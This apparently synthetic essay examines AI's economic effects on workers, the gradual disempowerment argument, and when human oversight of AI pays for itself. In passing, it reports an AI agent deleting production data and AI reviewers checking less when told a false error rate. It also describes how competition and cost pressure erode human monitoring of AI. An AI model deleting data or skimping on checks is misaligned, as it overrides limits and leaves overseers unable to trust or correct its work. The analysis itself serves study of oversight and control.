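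The East Coast union kept its veto rather than selling it for something lasting, so it will have to defend the veto again in 2030. By then the employers may have better machines to weigh against the cost of a strike, and the ban will last only if the union can still impose that cost. It probably can, because stopping the ports takes only a picket line that others respect, even if machines can do the members' work.

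Few workers could copy either union. If 45,000 bookkeepers scattered across the country went on strike for three days, their employers would mostly wait for them to come back.

### What unions have won on AI

Film and television writers had to strike for 148 days in 2023 to win their terms on AI. According to Bivens and Zipperer, the resulting contract lets writers use AI as a tool but bars studios from using it to undermine writers' claims to credit for their work. Writers' pay depends on credit, so without this rule a studio could have had AI produce a rough draft and paid a writer the lower rate for revising it. The contract therefore protects writers' pay rates as well as some of their jobs.

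Casino workers in Las Vegas won a different kind of protection the same year. If new technology eliminates a worker's job, the employer owes that worker $2,000 for each year of service, or $20,000 after ten years. That is a modest cost for permanently replacing someone, so it will rarely stop an employer from automating, but it does give the worker more to fall back on.

Other agreements mostly create opportunities to bargain later. Microsoft promised the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, that it would discuss how it uses AI and stay neutral when workers try to organize. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) adds that unions have won limits on surveillance and protections against displacement. Only about one in ten American employees belongs to a union, and the institute, a think tank with close ties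 to the labor movement, wants laws that make unions easier to form.

The writers' contract also shows that such a chokepoint has limits. It binds the studios that signed it, which still make most of the expensive films and series, but not a company abroad or an amateur with a video generator. If audiences come to accept what those other producers make, the studios will lose customers to them, and the writers' good terms will apply to a shrinking industry.

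### What weakened American workers?

Labor's share is at a record low of 52.7% on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) uses a broader measure and reports that pay and benefits made up less than half of gross domestic income. It also reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The broader measure covers the whole economy and leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show a fall over time from one to the other.

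AI may have caused little of even the most recent decline in labor's share. The economist Gregory Daco attributes the recent productivity gains mostly to older kinds of automation, cautious hiring and capital spending (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). Those gains have gone largely into profits, which reached a record 14.9% of GDP in the second quarter. Daco doesn't think labor's share has to stop falling at 50%.

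Older automation could still have weakened workers by making it easier to threaten them with replacement. Leduc and Liu's *Are Workers Losing to Robots?* (San Francisco Fed, 2019), written for a general audience, uses an earlier version of their model to estimate how much. Labor's share of income fell from about 63% in 2000 to 56% in 2018. The model implies that the share would have fallen only to about 59.5% if automation had stayed at its average level, so automation would account for about half of the fall.

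Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute blame policy instead. One of their examples is trucking, where employers use electronic devices to check how long drivers spend on the road. The same devices could show how long drivers wait at a port to collect a load, but during the shipping backlog of 2021 and 2022 many drivers waited for hours or days without pay. Bivens and Zipperer attribute this to the drivers' loss of union power since the 1970s. They suggest that a stronger union could have refused the devices or made employers use them to pay for waiting time.

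The example is good evidence that power affects how employers use a technology. It is weaker evidence about the labor share, because the timing doesn't fit well. Union membership fell from 18% of American employees in 1985 to about 13% in 2000, while labor's share stayed at around 63%. The low unemployment of the late 1990s may have temporarily masked the effect of weaker unions. But unemployment was also very low in 2018, and labor's share did not recover. That is easier to explain if employers had gained better alternatives to hiring in the meantime.

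The decline may even have raised average pay. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that the decline accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that caused it also raised productivity. It also estimates that more automation would raise average wages in all twelve countries studied, though some workers would lose. These estimates cover only pay, so they don't rule out that workers lose leverage as their wages rise.

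In May 2026 Bivens and Zipperer said their alarm about AI was still "pretty low," according to notes of the discussion published by the Economic Policy Institute (2026). They said that if they turn out to be wrong and AI greatly reduces the value of labor, they would redistribute ownership so that the gains don't go only to the people who own AI.

The bargaining example from the start of this section shows why the remedy changes. Suppose stronger unions raise the worker's weight, *b*, from 0.3 to 0.6. If the firm can't earn anything without the worker, the wage rises from $58,000 to $76,000. If the firm could earn $50,000 with AI alone, the same change raises the wage from $43,000 to only $46,000, because the worker and the firm have much less to divide. Even if Bivens and Zipperer are right about the past, their usual remedies could lose most of their effect.

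Income from outside the job protects the worker better than a stronger union does. If the worker in the second case received $55,000 a year from a share in AI companies, but only while out of work, no wage would satisfy both sides, and the firm would automate the job. The worker would be unemployed but $9,000 a year better off than with the stronger union. If the income continued during employment, it wouldn't discourage anyone from working. Either way, AI's current owners would have to agree to give up some of what they own or be outvoted, so this remedy depends more on workers' political power than on their value to an employer.

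## Does variety in tasks answer the gradual disempowerment argument?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that workers who can no longer bargain for higher pay can't count on voting themselves a share of what AI produces. Governments, markets and cultures have kept serving people because they depended on them, the paper argues, and automation could gradually end that dependence without any AI system rebelling or disobeying. Variety in tasks can slow this down, but people could keep plenty of work and still lose the particular tasks that made governments and companies pay attention to them.

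### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People keep these systems serving them in two ways. One is explicit control, which means deliberate attempts to steer society, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is *implicit alignment*, the influence people have on a system simply because it can't run without them.

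Buying a cup of coffee illustrates the implicit kind. Most of the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply it have never thought about the customer's welfare. They supply coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because somebody pays them to work. Governments likewise need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Ideas depend on people too, since a belief that ruined every community that held it would tend to disappear with those communities.

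The next premise is that AI weakens both kinds of influence. If AI does most of the work, companies and governments lose less when people withhold theirs, so implicit alignment weakens. Explicit control also weakens, because strikes are less of a threat, consumers account for less of total spending, and voters struggle to follow laws that AI helped to write. AI may also pursue harmful incentives more effectively. A company that wants to sell something addictive currently has to find people willing to design and market it, and AI could remove that need.

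The last premises concern how the damage spreads. Companies that profit from automation can spend some of that money on lobbying and advertising, which makes laws and public attitudes friendlier to automation and so leads to more of it. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still afford to live, but they depend for that income on a government that no longer needs their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if all these systems drift in the same direction, people could end up unable to command resources or influence what happens to them.

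### Relative and absolute disempowerment

In *relative disempowerment*, people stay as rich as before, or get richer, while their share of influence shrinks. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which 60 go to wages, and the government takes 30% of all income. The economy then triples to 300 while wages stay at 60. Workers are no poorer and still pay 18 units of tax, but their share of the government's revenue falls from 60% to 20%.

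Kulveit and colleagues describe a cultural version of this. Many Indigenous peoples in North America now produce more elaborate art than ever and reach larger audiences with it, yet they have little influence over the states they live in.

In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet their basic needs even though the economy is rich. For example, a household's income might double from $50,000 to $100,000 while AI companies bid up land and energy prices until the household's food, housing and heating cost $110,000. Relative disempowerment makes this harder to prevent because people may have too little influence to respond by the time prices rise.

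People who live comfortably may not mind having less influence, and could reasonably ask why relative disempowerment is a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people would lose the ability to direct the world's resources toward whatever they care about. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that this loss is permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of reversing it. The loss is not yet permanent in a society that has handed most decisions to AI but can still vote to take them back and have that vote carried out.

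### What variety does to each premise

| Premise | What variety in tasks changes |
|---|---|
| Society serves people partly because it needs them | Nothing, since this is a claim about how things have worked so far |
| AI reduces that need | It slows the reduction and leaves some groups essential for longer |
| Less need means weaker strikes, votes and spending | It depends on which tasks people keep |
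| AI pursues harmful incentives more effectively | Little, except where a person still has to carry out the order |
| Damage spreads among economy, state and culture | It could slow the spread or speed it up |

The third row matters most. Hairdressers may keep their jobs longer than tax inspectors because customers like to talk to them, but a government can function without hairdressers. If the remaining human work adds little to a state's revenue, security or major decisions, the state has little reason to fear losing it.

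Jobs that survive because customers prefer a person also need someone willing and able to pay for them. *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives the example of teachers. Parents may always want a human to teach their children, but that doesn't give a government a reason to fund schools once it stops gaining from an educated workforce. Parents could pay the teachers themselves if they had an income. But people who earn a living by selling services to one another still have to buy things like electricity from outside the group, so someone in the group must also bring in money from outside.

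Task variety could slow the spread of damage if some institutions keep their human staff while others automate. Human-staffed courts and regulators might restrain fully automated companies. But the companies would be richer and faster than the officials supervising them, and they could use that advantage to weaken the rules. Even without AI, tobacco companies used money and lobbyists to influence laws and public attitudes for decades.

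### Two economies with the same labor share

Wages could make up 20% of income in two different economies. In the first, people do part of the work in every industry and public office, including the electricity grid, the army and the courts. In the second, people do all the work in care, teaching, hospitality and live performance, and machines do everything else.

| | Human work spread widely | Human work in a few services |
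|---|---|---|
| Labor share | 20% | 20% |
| Share of tax revenue from wages, at a single tax rate | 20% | 20% |
| Output lost if everyone stops work | 36% to 100% | 20% |
| Government functions that would stop | Many | Almost none |
| Officials who could refuse an order | Some in every office | None |

In the first column, the 36% assumes an elasticity of substitution of 2 between human and machine work. The 100% assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which makes human work a bottleneck. In the second economy, people can withdraw only their own services. A teachers' strike is disruptive today because parents have to stay home from work, but in that economy most parents' absence from work would hardly affect anything outside the human services.

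A complete walkout is unlikely in either economy, but people in public jobs can also exert influence on their own. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a clerk can leak a document. Kulveit and colleagues treat this discretion as an important limit on governments. It disappears when AI takes over those jobs, no matter how many people still work elsewhere.

The labor share can therefore mislead in both directions. People could keep a good deal of power with a labor share of only 2% if those earning it included every general, every judge and the engineers who can shut down data centers. But most of that power would belong to those few people, and Mohseni's bargaining model gives everyone else reason to worry about how they would use it.

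The evidence on AI's abilities suggests that the second economy is more likely. AI is improving at most kinds of desk work at the same time, and much of government is desk work. Policing and soldiering involve physical tasks that may take longer to automate. Laws could also require officials to be human after AI can replace them, but then people would depend on the law rather than on the variety of tasks.

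### Oil and the intelligence curse

Drago and Laine apply a similar argument to states and companies. They think powerful organizations invest in ordinary people because people bring in money and can threaten the organizations' hold on power. Once AI brings in the money instead, they expect an *intelligence curse*. Governments would have less reason to pay for schools, roads or fair courts, and companies would have less reason to pay good salaries.

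Drago and Laine model the idea on the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and poorer citizens than expected. A state that lives on resource income, called a *rentier state*, doesn't need a productive population to tax. They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil brings in about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. They expect the AI version to be worse, because oil eventually runs out and the oil industry still needs workers.

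However, oil states turn out very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

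The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Rulers built welfare states if they feared an uprising and otherwise kept the money. On this account, Oman's government served people it didn't need because they could still harm it. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would protect anyone from a government with advanced AI, which could detect a revolt early and defeat it with drones. They add that a ruler who buys off the public can return to repression later.

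Researchers also disagree about whether oil causes dictatorship. Many earlier studies compared countries over fairly short periods. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo object in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that such comparisons miss lasting differences between countries. A country may depend on oil because bad government kept it from developing anything else. Haber and Menaldo used much longer historical records and, as Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations summarizes it, concluded that resource extraction doesn't make democracy less likely.

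*The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviewed the research and still found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Foreign companies controlled much of the oil in developing countries until the 1970s, so a study that covers earlier decades includes many years in which oil gave local rulers relatively little money.

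The findings are compatible if oil does more to preserve dictatorships than to destroy democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that already had fairly strong democracies did not. Norway is the best-known example. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and its people are among the richest and happiest in the world.

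Norway is only a partial counterexample to the gradual disempowerment argument. It shows that a democracy can handle a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' labor, but about 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and gas, and the country still needs its people to work. We don't know whether a democracy can survive when almost all of its income comes from something other than its citizens' labor, because no democracy has yet been in that position.

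### Taxes, armies and the vote

Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that states became more responsive to their citizens because they needed taxes and soldiers from them. Taxes seem to be the weaker of these two reasons today. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with most of their argument, doubts in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that paying taxes matters so much. He cites Mitt Romney's 2012 complaint about the 47% of Americans who paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote. Mowshowitz thinks people's ability to rebel or stop working matters more.

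Armies are some of the best examples for the argument. Drago and Laine, following a 2024 paper by MacInnes and colleagues, contrast bronze weapons with iron ones. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and as mass infantry replaced the chariot, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. AI could reverse this change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could build a machine army and police force designed to be completely loyal, and use them to suppress uprisings.

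But governments have often needed people to fight without giving them much say. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1814, and from 1849 to 1918 it elected its parliament by dividing voters into three classes according to the tax they paid. The richest 5% or so chose as many electors as the poorest 80%. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men in 1918, after a war that had required millions of them, but it excluded women under 30, even though they had made many of the shells.

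Countries have also extended the vote without a war, as New Zealand did for women in 1893, and people have kept the vote after the need that helped them win it ended. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, largely because it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam. When it ended the draft two years later, 18-year-olds kept the vote.

Slavery shows most clearly that people can be needed without having influence. Planters in the American South depended completely on the people they enslaved, but those people had no political rights because the planters could use force to stop them from leaving or refusing to work.

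Dependence seems most reliably to encourage investment in people. A government that needs skilled workers has good reason to keep them healthy and teach them to read, but it can do that without letting them choose their rulers, as China has shown. Even the schooling may not be entirely for the pupils' benefit. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan as evidence that states built schools because they needed educated citizens, but she argues that many governments built them to teach obedience after violent unrest.

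The history therefore supports a weaker claim than Kulveit and colleagues need. Being necessary has often helped people gain influence, especially when they could also organize or fight. But it has not been enough on its own, and people have sometimes kept their rights after they were no longer needed. Those cases all come from states that still needed most of their citizens for something, because no state has ever been able to do without nearly all of its people at once.

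### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks gradual disempowerment is unlikely to be so smooth. His main objection is that the feedback in these scenarios runs only one way, with automation leading to more automation while the public looks on. In past upheavals, people interpreted what was happening to them, formed movements and fought back, and he expects them to respond to AI the same way. The workers now at risk include many skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier victims of automation.

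He uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which such a reaction becomes strong enough to redirect AI. It could come before AI is very capable, because people respond to what they expect as well as what has happened. A forecast of disempowerment might even help prevent it by frightening people into action.

Jedlička's historical examples are less encouraging than his conclusion. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812 but did not stop their spread. Farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots, which began in 1830. Parliament widened the vote in 1832, and many historians think fear of revolution helped persuade it, but most farm workers did not get the vote until 1884. Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had only a brief direct effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen those in power.

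He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's stronger protections for workers might soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would let it restrict AI if it wished. Variety among countries could matter as much as variety among tasks, because others could copy a country that keeps its people influential. Kulveit and colleagues worry instead that countries that limit AI will fall behind, and that the most powerful economies will be those whose people have the least influence. A party that restricts AI to prevent unrest may also protect people's jobs without giving them more influence.

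Another objection concerns speed. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but they think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI might find new drugs quickly but clinical trials could still take years. They also think the gap between checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents produced.

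If they are right, variety in tasks and slow institutions both give people more time than you would expect from AI's test scores. But a slow process can still end in disempowerment. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutional slowness could become a reason to remove people from decisions. Officials come to see human deliberation as an expensive bottleneck and hand more decisions to AI. People then get less practice at making decisions, so their deliberation looks even less worthwhile. They keep their votes and formal authority while AI makes the actual decisions.

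Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions need serious reform, and they criticize people who treat preserving the status quo as a goal in itself. Their disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is therefore narrower than it first appears. Both groups think institutions have to change, but they disagree about how much time there is and whether competition will push people out of institutions before those institutions change.

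### What can outlast economic need

Retired people are good evidence that influence can survive the loss of economic usefulness. Most do no paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and own a great deal, and governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. If everyone were in a pensioner's position, perhaps votes, property and legal rights could support everyone.

Pensioners, however, live in a society that still depends on other people's work. Workers pay for many of the pensions, partly because they expect to receive pensions themselves and would otherwise have to support their parents. Police officers and judges, who have parents too, enforce pensioners' rights. If everyone in a country were in effect retired, these supports would exist only if AI or its owners provided them.

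Ownership protects people better than wages do if AI takes over most work, but it may not preserve their influence. Suppose a family's savings grow by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After twenty years the family is 2.7 times as rich, but its share of the economy has fallen by 93%. Kulveit and colleagues mention the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. A family that owned shares in the fastest-growing companies would do much better, so it is important that ordinary people own some of them.

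The economist Tyler Cowen objects that people will own the AI systems and so control them. Mowshowitz replies that owners will give AI more and more freedom, because those who insist on approving each decision will lose business to those who don't. Neither claim is certain. An owner who can replace the management or sell the company has some control even without understanding the company's daily decisions. That control is weaker if every available replacement is also an AI that the owner can't evaluate.

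Laws can last for centuries, and a constitution could guarantee people an income, a vote and the right to overrule AI, but someone has to enforce it. As Mohseni points out, once people can no longer enforce it themselves, their protection depends on whether the enforcer is on their side. A constitution would be safest if it kept human judges, soldiers and election officials in place. This would in effect create essential human tasks by law, rather than relying on AI to leave some for people.

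### Does delay help people act or hide the loss?

Imagine a country where workers could shut down ten essential functions, such as the electricity grid, the courts and the police. Every two years the government automates one of them, and everyone who loses a job finds another as a carer or a tour guide at the same pay. After fourteen years, employment and wages haven't changed, but workers can shut down only three of the functions. Voters who judged their position by their pay would have seen no reason to act.

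Rising pay could make the loss of bargaining power even harder to notice. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages grow as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. People would be most satisfied shortly before losing most of their bargaining power. A sudden wave of unemployment would be more painful, but it might provoke a political response while governments still needed people for other things.

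Better measurements would make delay less misleading. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labor and other capital, and tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes. They would also monitor how complicated laws become, as a sign of whether people can still understand them. Drago and Laine's breakdown of state revenue would be easier to collect, since governments already publish the figures. Another possible measure, based on the example of the ten functions, is which essential services would stop if their human staff refused to work, and for how long.

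Measurement helps only if people use the time it gives them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI before they lose their incentive to serve citizens. The point about timing is sound, because a tax is easier to pass while the companies that would pay it are still fairly small and the voters who want it can still put pressure on governments. But the paper weakens its case by listing Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, when Oman is one of the better examples of an oil state that shared its wealth.

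A tax alone would leave people dependent on whoever distributes the money. Giving them shares outright would reduce that dependence, though they would still need courts to protect their property. Kulveit and colleagues believe that people can still intervene, but they think direct limits on AI's influence would mostly be stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the harder companies and states will try to get around them.

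Delay is therefore valuable, but mainly to countries that use it to prepare. When Norway found oil in 1969, it had been independent for more than sixty years and had been a democracy with a capable civil service for decades. Few plausible estimates of how long task variety will hold AI back reach sixty years, so most countries would have to rely largely on the institutions they already have.

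## Can human oversight of AI pay for itself?

*Human oversight* means people checking, approving, correcting or stopping what AI systems do. A law can require a human judge, but in most workplaces the employer decides whether to pay people to check what AI produces. Oversight can easily pay for itself while AI makes expensive mistakes that people can spot. As AI improves, reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch, but their wages stay the same.

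### When review saves a firm money

A firm gains from having people review AI's work when:

error rate × loss per error × fraction of errors caught > cost of review and delay

Suppose an insurer's AI gets 2% of claims wrong, each mistake costs the insurer $5,000, and a reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes. Reviewing a claim is then worth 0.02 × $5,000 × 0.6 = $60. If the reviewer's time costs $30 and the delay costs $10, the insurer gains $20 per claim reviewed. If the error rate falls to 0.5%, a review is worth only $15, and the insurer loses $25 on each one. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 1.3%.

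This calculation leaves out losses that fall on other people. If each mistake also costs customers and their families $50,000, a review at the 0.5% error rate is worth $165 to everyone combined, and it stays worth its $40 cost until the error rate drops to 0.12%. At error rates between 1.3% and 0.12%, the insurer saves money by dropping reviews that society would be better off keeping. If errors halve every year, error rates stay in this range for about three and a half years. Each further tenfold increase in the total harm per mistake adds 3.3 years, so the insurer's incentive to keep reviews is least reliable for rare, disastrous failures.

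*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of the whole economy. In the model, a firm spends more on verification when it faces more liability or deploys more AI agents, and less when the agents are better aligned with what people want. If nobody makes the firm pay for failures, it spends the least it feasibly can on verification.

They expect AI's work to get cheaper much faster than checking it does. More computing lowers the cost of doing a task, whereas the cost of verifying it depends on people:

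cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the truth is known ÷ expert's experience

A programmer finds out in seconds whether code compiles, but an investor may wait years to find out whether a company was a good bet. Experience helps experts judge without waiting, but it also raises their wages. If an expert checks twice as fast but charges three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

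### Which tasks keep reviewers longest

The following table applies the firm's rule to four tasks with invented costs. It assumes that AI gets 2% of cases wrong in each task today, that this error rate halves every year, and that reviewers catch 60% of the errors.

| Task | Loss per error | Cost of review | Review stops paying below | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product description | $100 | $5 | 8.3% | Already past |
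| Insurance claim | $5,000 | $40 | 1.3% | 7 months |
| Commercial contract | $200,000 | $400 | 0.33% | 2.6 years |
| Bridge design | $50 million | $20,000 | 0.07% | 4.9 years |

An error in the bridge design costs 10,000 times as much as an error in the claim, but review of the design pays for itself for only about four years longer, partly because the design costs 500 times as much to check. The times in the last column also depend heavily on the assumption that errors halve every year. At the pace of improvement in the graded answers that Mertens and colleagues collected, halving would take about three years, and all of these times would triple.

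When tasks are hard to verify, demand for human reviewers could rise or fall. If only an experienced person can tell good work from bad, a firm can't easily hand the checking to another AI, so the reviewer is harder to replace. But reviewing such work is slow and catches fewer errors, so the firm may stop checking it. Catalini and colleagues call this combination of cheap automation and unaffordable verification the "Runaway Risk Zone".

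Even experts can disagree about what counts as good work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI on professional tasks, people from the relevant occupations compared pieces of work without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them. They agreed with one another only 71% of the time, although each comparison took over an hour on average.

Legal responsibility also keeps reviewers in place. A hospital may want a doctor to approve a diagnosis even if the doctor rarely changes it, because a patient can hold the doctor and the hospital to account.

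When tasks vary, human oversight can survive in some after it has disappeared from others. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) models a firm that gives each task to a person or an AI, whichever costs less after allowing for risk. Usually, one of them does all the work on any single task. An organization can still employ both, either because its tasks differ or because a rule requires some human involvement. But when AI becomes cheaper for a particular task, the firm can abruptly switch that task from a person to AI.

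### Checking everything, a sample or the exceptions

Firms can also save money by reviewing less of the work. Suppose the insurer handles 10,000 claims, and 70% of the errors are in the 10% of claims that its AI can flag as least certain. The totals below add the cost of review to the insurer's losses from the remaining errors.

| Claims that people review | Number reviewed | Total cost at 2% errors | Total cost at 0.5% errors |
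|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1,000,000 | $250,000 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | $980,000 | $275,000 |
| All | 10,000 | $800,000 | $500,000 |
| The 10% that AI flags | 1,000 | $620,000 | $185,000 |

Reviewing the exceptions is cheapest at both error rates, and it pays for itself until the overall error rate falls to about 0.2%. This keeps oversight affordable for longer, but it needs only a tenth as many reviewers.

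The method depends on AI flagging when it might be wrong. In a 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Narayanan distinguishes two kinds of agent with 70% accuracy. One always succeeds at 70% of tasks and always fails at the rest, while the other has a 30% chance of failing at any task. A firm using the first can send the difficult tasks to people, but a firm using the second has to check everything unless the agent can detect its failures afterward. Narayanan's team found that agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes the ability to detect their own errors, improved by only five or ten percentage points.

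Random samples catch few errors, but they can reveal mistakes that AI makes confidently and never flags. The firm can also use them to determine whether it can safely stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that the number of error-free drafts needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given level is roughly three divided by that level. For the insurer's 1.3%, that is about 225 claims without a mistake. If reviewers catch only 60% of mistakes, they need to check about 375 claims and find none.

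Another AI could check the claims too. Suppose it costs $1 a claim and catches 60% of the errors, which reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.8%. A human review after that is worth at most $24, so the insurer drops it, even though its original AI has not improved. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers can create false confidence because they may share the blind spots of the AI they check. The remaining errors would then be the ones that most need a person, but a firm that sees only fewer known errors may not realize this.

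### How review time limits the gain from faster AI

If people check everything, their time limits how much a firm can gain from faster AI:

speedup = time by hand ÷ (AI's time + review time)

Tasks in the GDPval test take an expert nearly seven hours on average. The table uses round numbers close to those from the test, with 400 minutes to do a task by hand and 110 minutes to review AI's version.

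| AI's time | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 210 minutes | 1.9 times |
| 10 minutes | 120 minutes | 3.3 times |
| 1 minute | 111 minutes | 3.6 times |
| None | 110 minutes | 3.6 times |

Making AI ten times faster helps a lot in the first step but very little in the second. These figures also assume that AI's version never needs redoing. Lijo contrasts OpenAI's announcement that AI could do GDPval tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts with the test's own estimate for GPT-5, which was 1.12 to 1.39 times faster once an expert had reviewed the work and redone what failed. As AI gets faster, a firm gains more by removing the reviewer.

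Reviewers can also spend less time on each piece of work as AI improves. In Lijo's model, a reviewer looks for an error for as long as the search is worth the time. In the main example, an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, and it costs 600 minutes if it escapes. The best checking time is:

minutes of checking = 5 × ln(AI's error rate ÷ 0.85%)

This gives about 12 minutes of checking when AI is wrong 10% of the time, 4 minutes at 2%, and none at 0.85% or below. Whenever AI's error rate is 0.85% or higher, 0.85% of the finished work contains an error. As AI improves, the reviewer spends less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate until AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. Making errors easier to find, for instance by linking every figure to its source, would improve accuracy sooner.

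### Do people improve AI's work?

A firm deciding whether to keep its reviewers needs to know whether people with AI do better than AI alone. Many studies instead compare people who use AI with people who don't, which shows whether AI helps people.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with detection results published in 2025, illustrates the difference. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the trial, which included more than 100,000 women, AI scored mammograms for risk, and a second radiologist read only the riskiest. Radiologists with AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers than those using the standard method. This is strong evidence for reviewing the exceptions more closely, but no group in the trial used AI alone, so it can't show how much the remaining radiologist added.

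In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments that did allow this comparison. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than AI at the task and to hurt when AI was better, presumably because people overruled it at the wrong times. Most of the AI systems in those experiments were far weaker than today's, which are better than people at many more tasks. If the pattern still holds, human review would now reduce quality in more cases than before.

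People may also trust AI too much. Lijo describes an experiment in which researchers gave consultants an ordinary-looking task that they knew AI handled badly. Consultants with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. In Lijo's own model, a reviewer who thinks AI is wrong 1% of the time, when the true rate is 10%, checks for less than a minute instead of 12. The reviewer saves about 12 minutes, which a manager who looked only at the time sheet would reward, but 8.5% of the work goes out with an error, and dealing with the extra errors brings the net loss to 33.5 minutes.

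Lijo tested this prediction on AI reviewers, which checked business summaries against company filings. When Lijo told them the drafting AI's true error rate, no summaries went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo told them the rate was a tenth of its true value, they checked seven fewer of the nine figures, and 22.5% of the summaries went out with a wrong figure. People might respond less drastically, since the AI reviewers tended to check either everything or nothing.

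Even a reviewer who knows the true error rate will find rare errors hard to catch. Someone who reviews 50 claims a day will see about one mistake a day at a 2% error rate, but only one every 200 working days at 0.01%. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms in the 1980s, recommended giving operators "artificial assistance" to help them notice rare events, with alarms if necessary. *AI and the ironies of automation* contrasts the care engineers have put into control rooms with the usual plan for AI agents, in which one person supervises a fleet of them. If boredom halves the insurer's catch rate, a review at the 0.5% error rate is worth $7.50 instead of $15.

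### Will competition remove overseers or multiply them?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies that insist on strict human oversight will lose out to competitors. The insurance example shows when this is likely. Suppose AI costs $20 a claim, and one insurer has people review every claim while its rival reviews none.

| Situation | Cost per claim with review | Cost per claim without review |
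|---|---|---|
| 2% errors, insurer bears the loss | $100 | $120 |
| 0.5% errors, insurer bears the loss | $70 | $45 |
| Any error rate, others bear the loss | $60 | $20 |

Competition favors the insurer that reviews claims carefully in the first row, but puts it at a disadvantage in the other two. There, it can charge $25 or $40 more only if customers value the review and can tell that it happened. They often can't tell, because a wrong decision on a claim may look much like a right one.

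In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor were more hopeful. They predicted that people and organizations would stay in control of advanced AI and that "AI control" would make up a growing part of people's jobs. In a 2026 keynote, Narayanan compared these workers to crane operators, who decide where the load goes while the crane does the lifting. He estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of software work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result, and these parts may be growing.

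In the keynote, Narayanan also explains why firms might not remove people as quickly as Kulveit and colleagues fear. He argues that, for now, an AI agent can have any two of these properties but not all three: being general-purpose, working on high-stakes tasks and running without supervision. Companies that rushed to automate have run into costs and legal trouble, for example when an agent deleted production data. They bear these losses themselves, so competition gives them a reason to keep people in charge.

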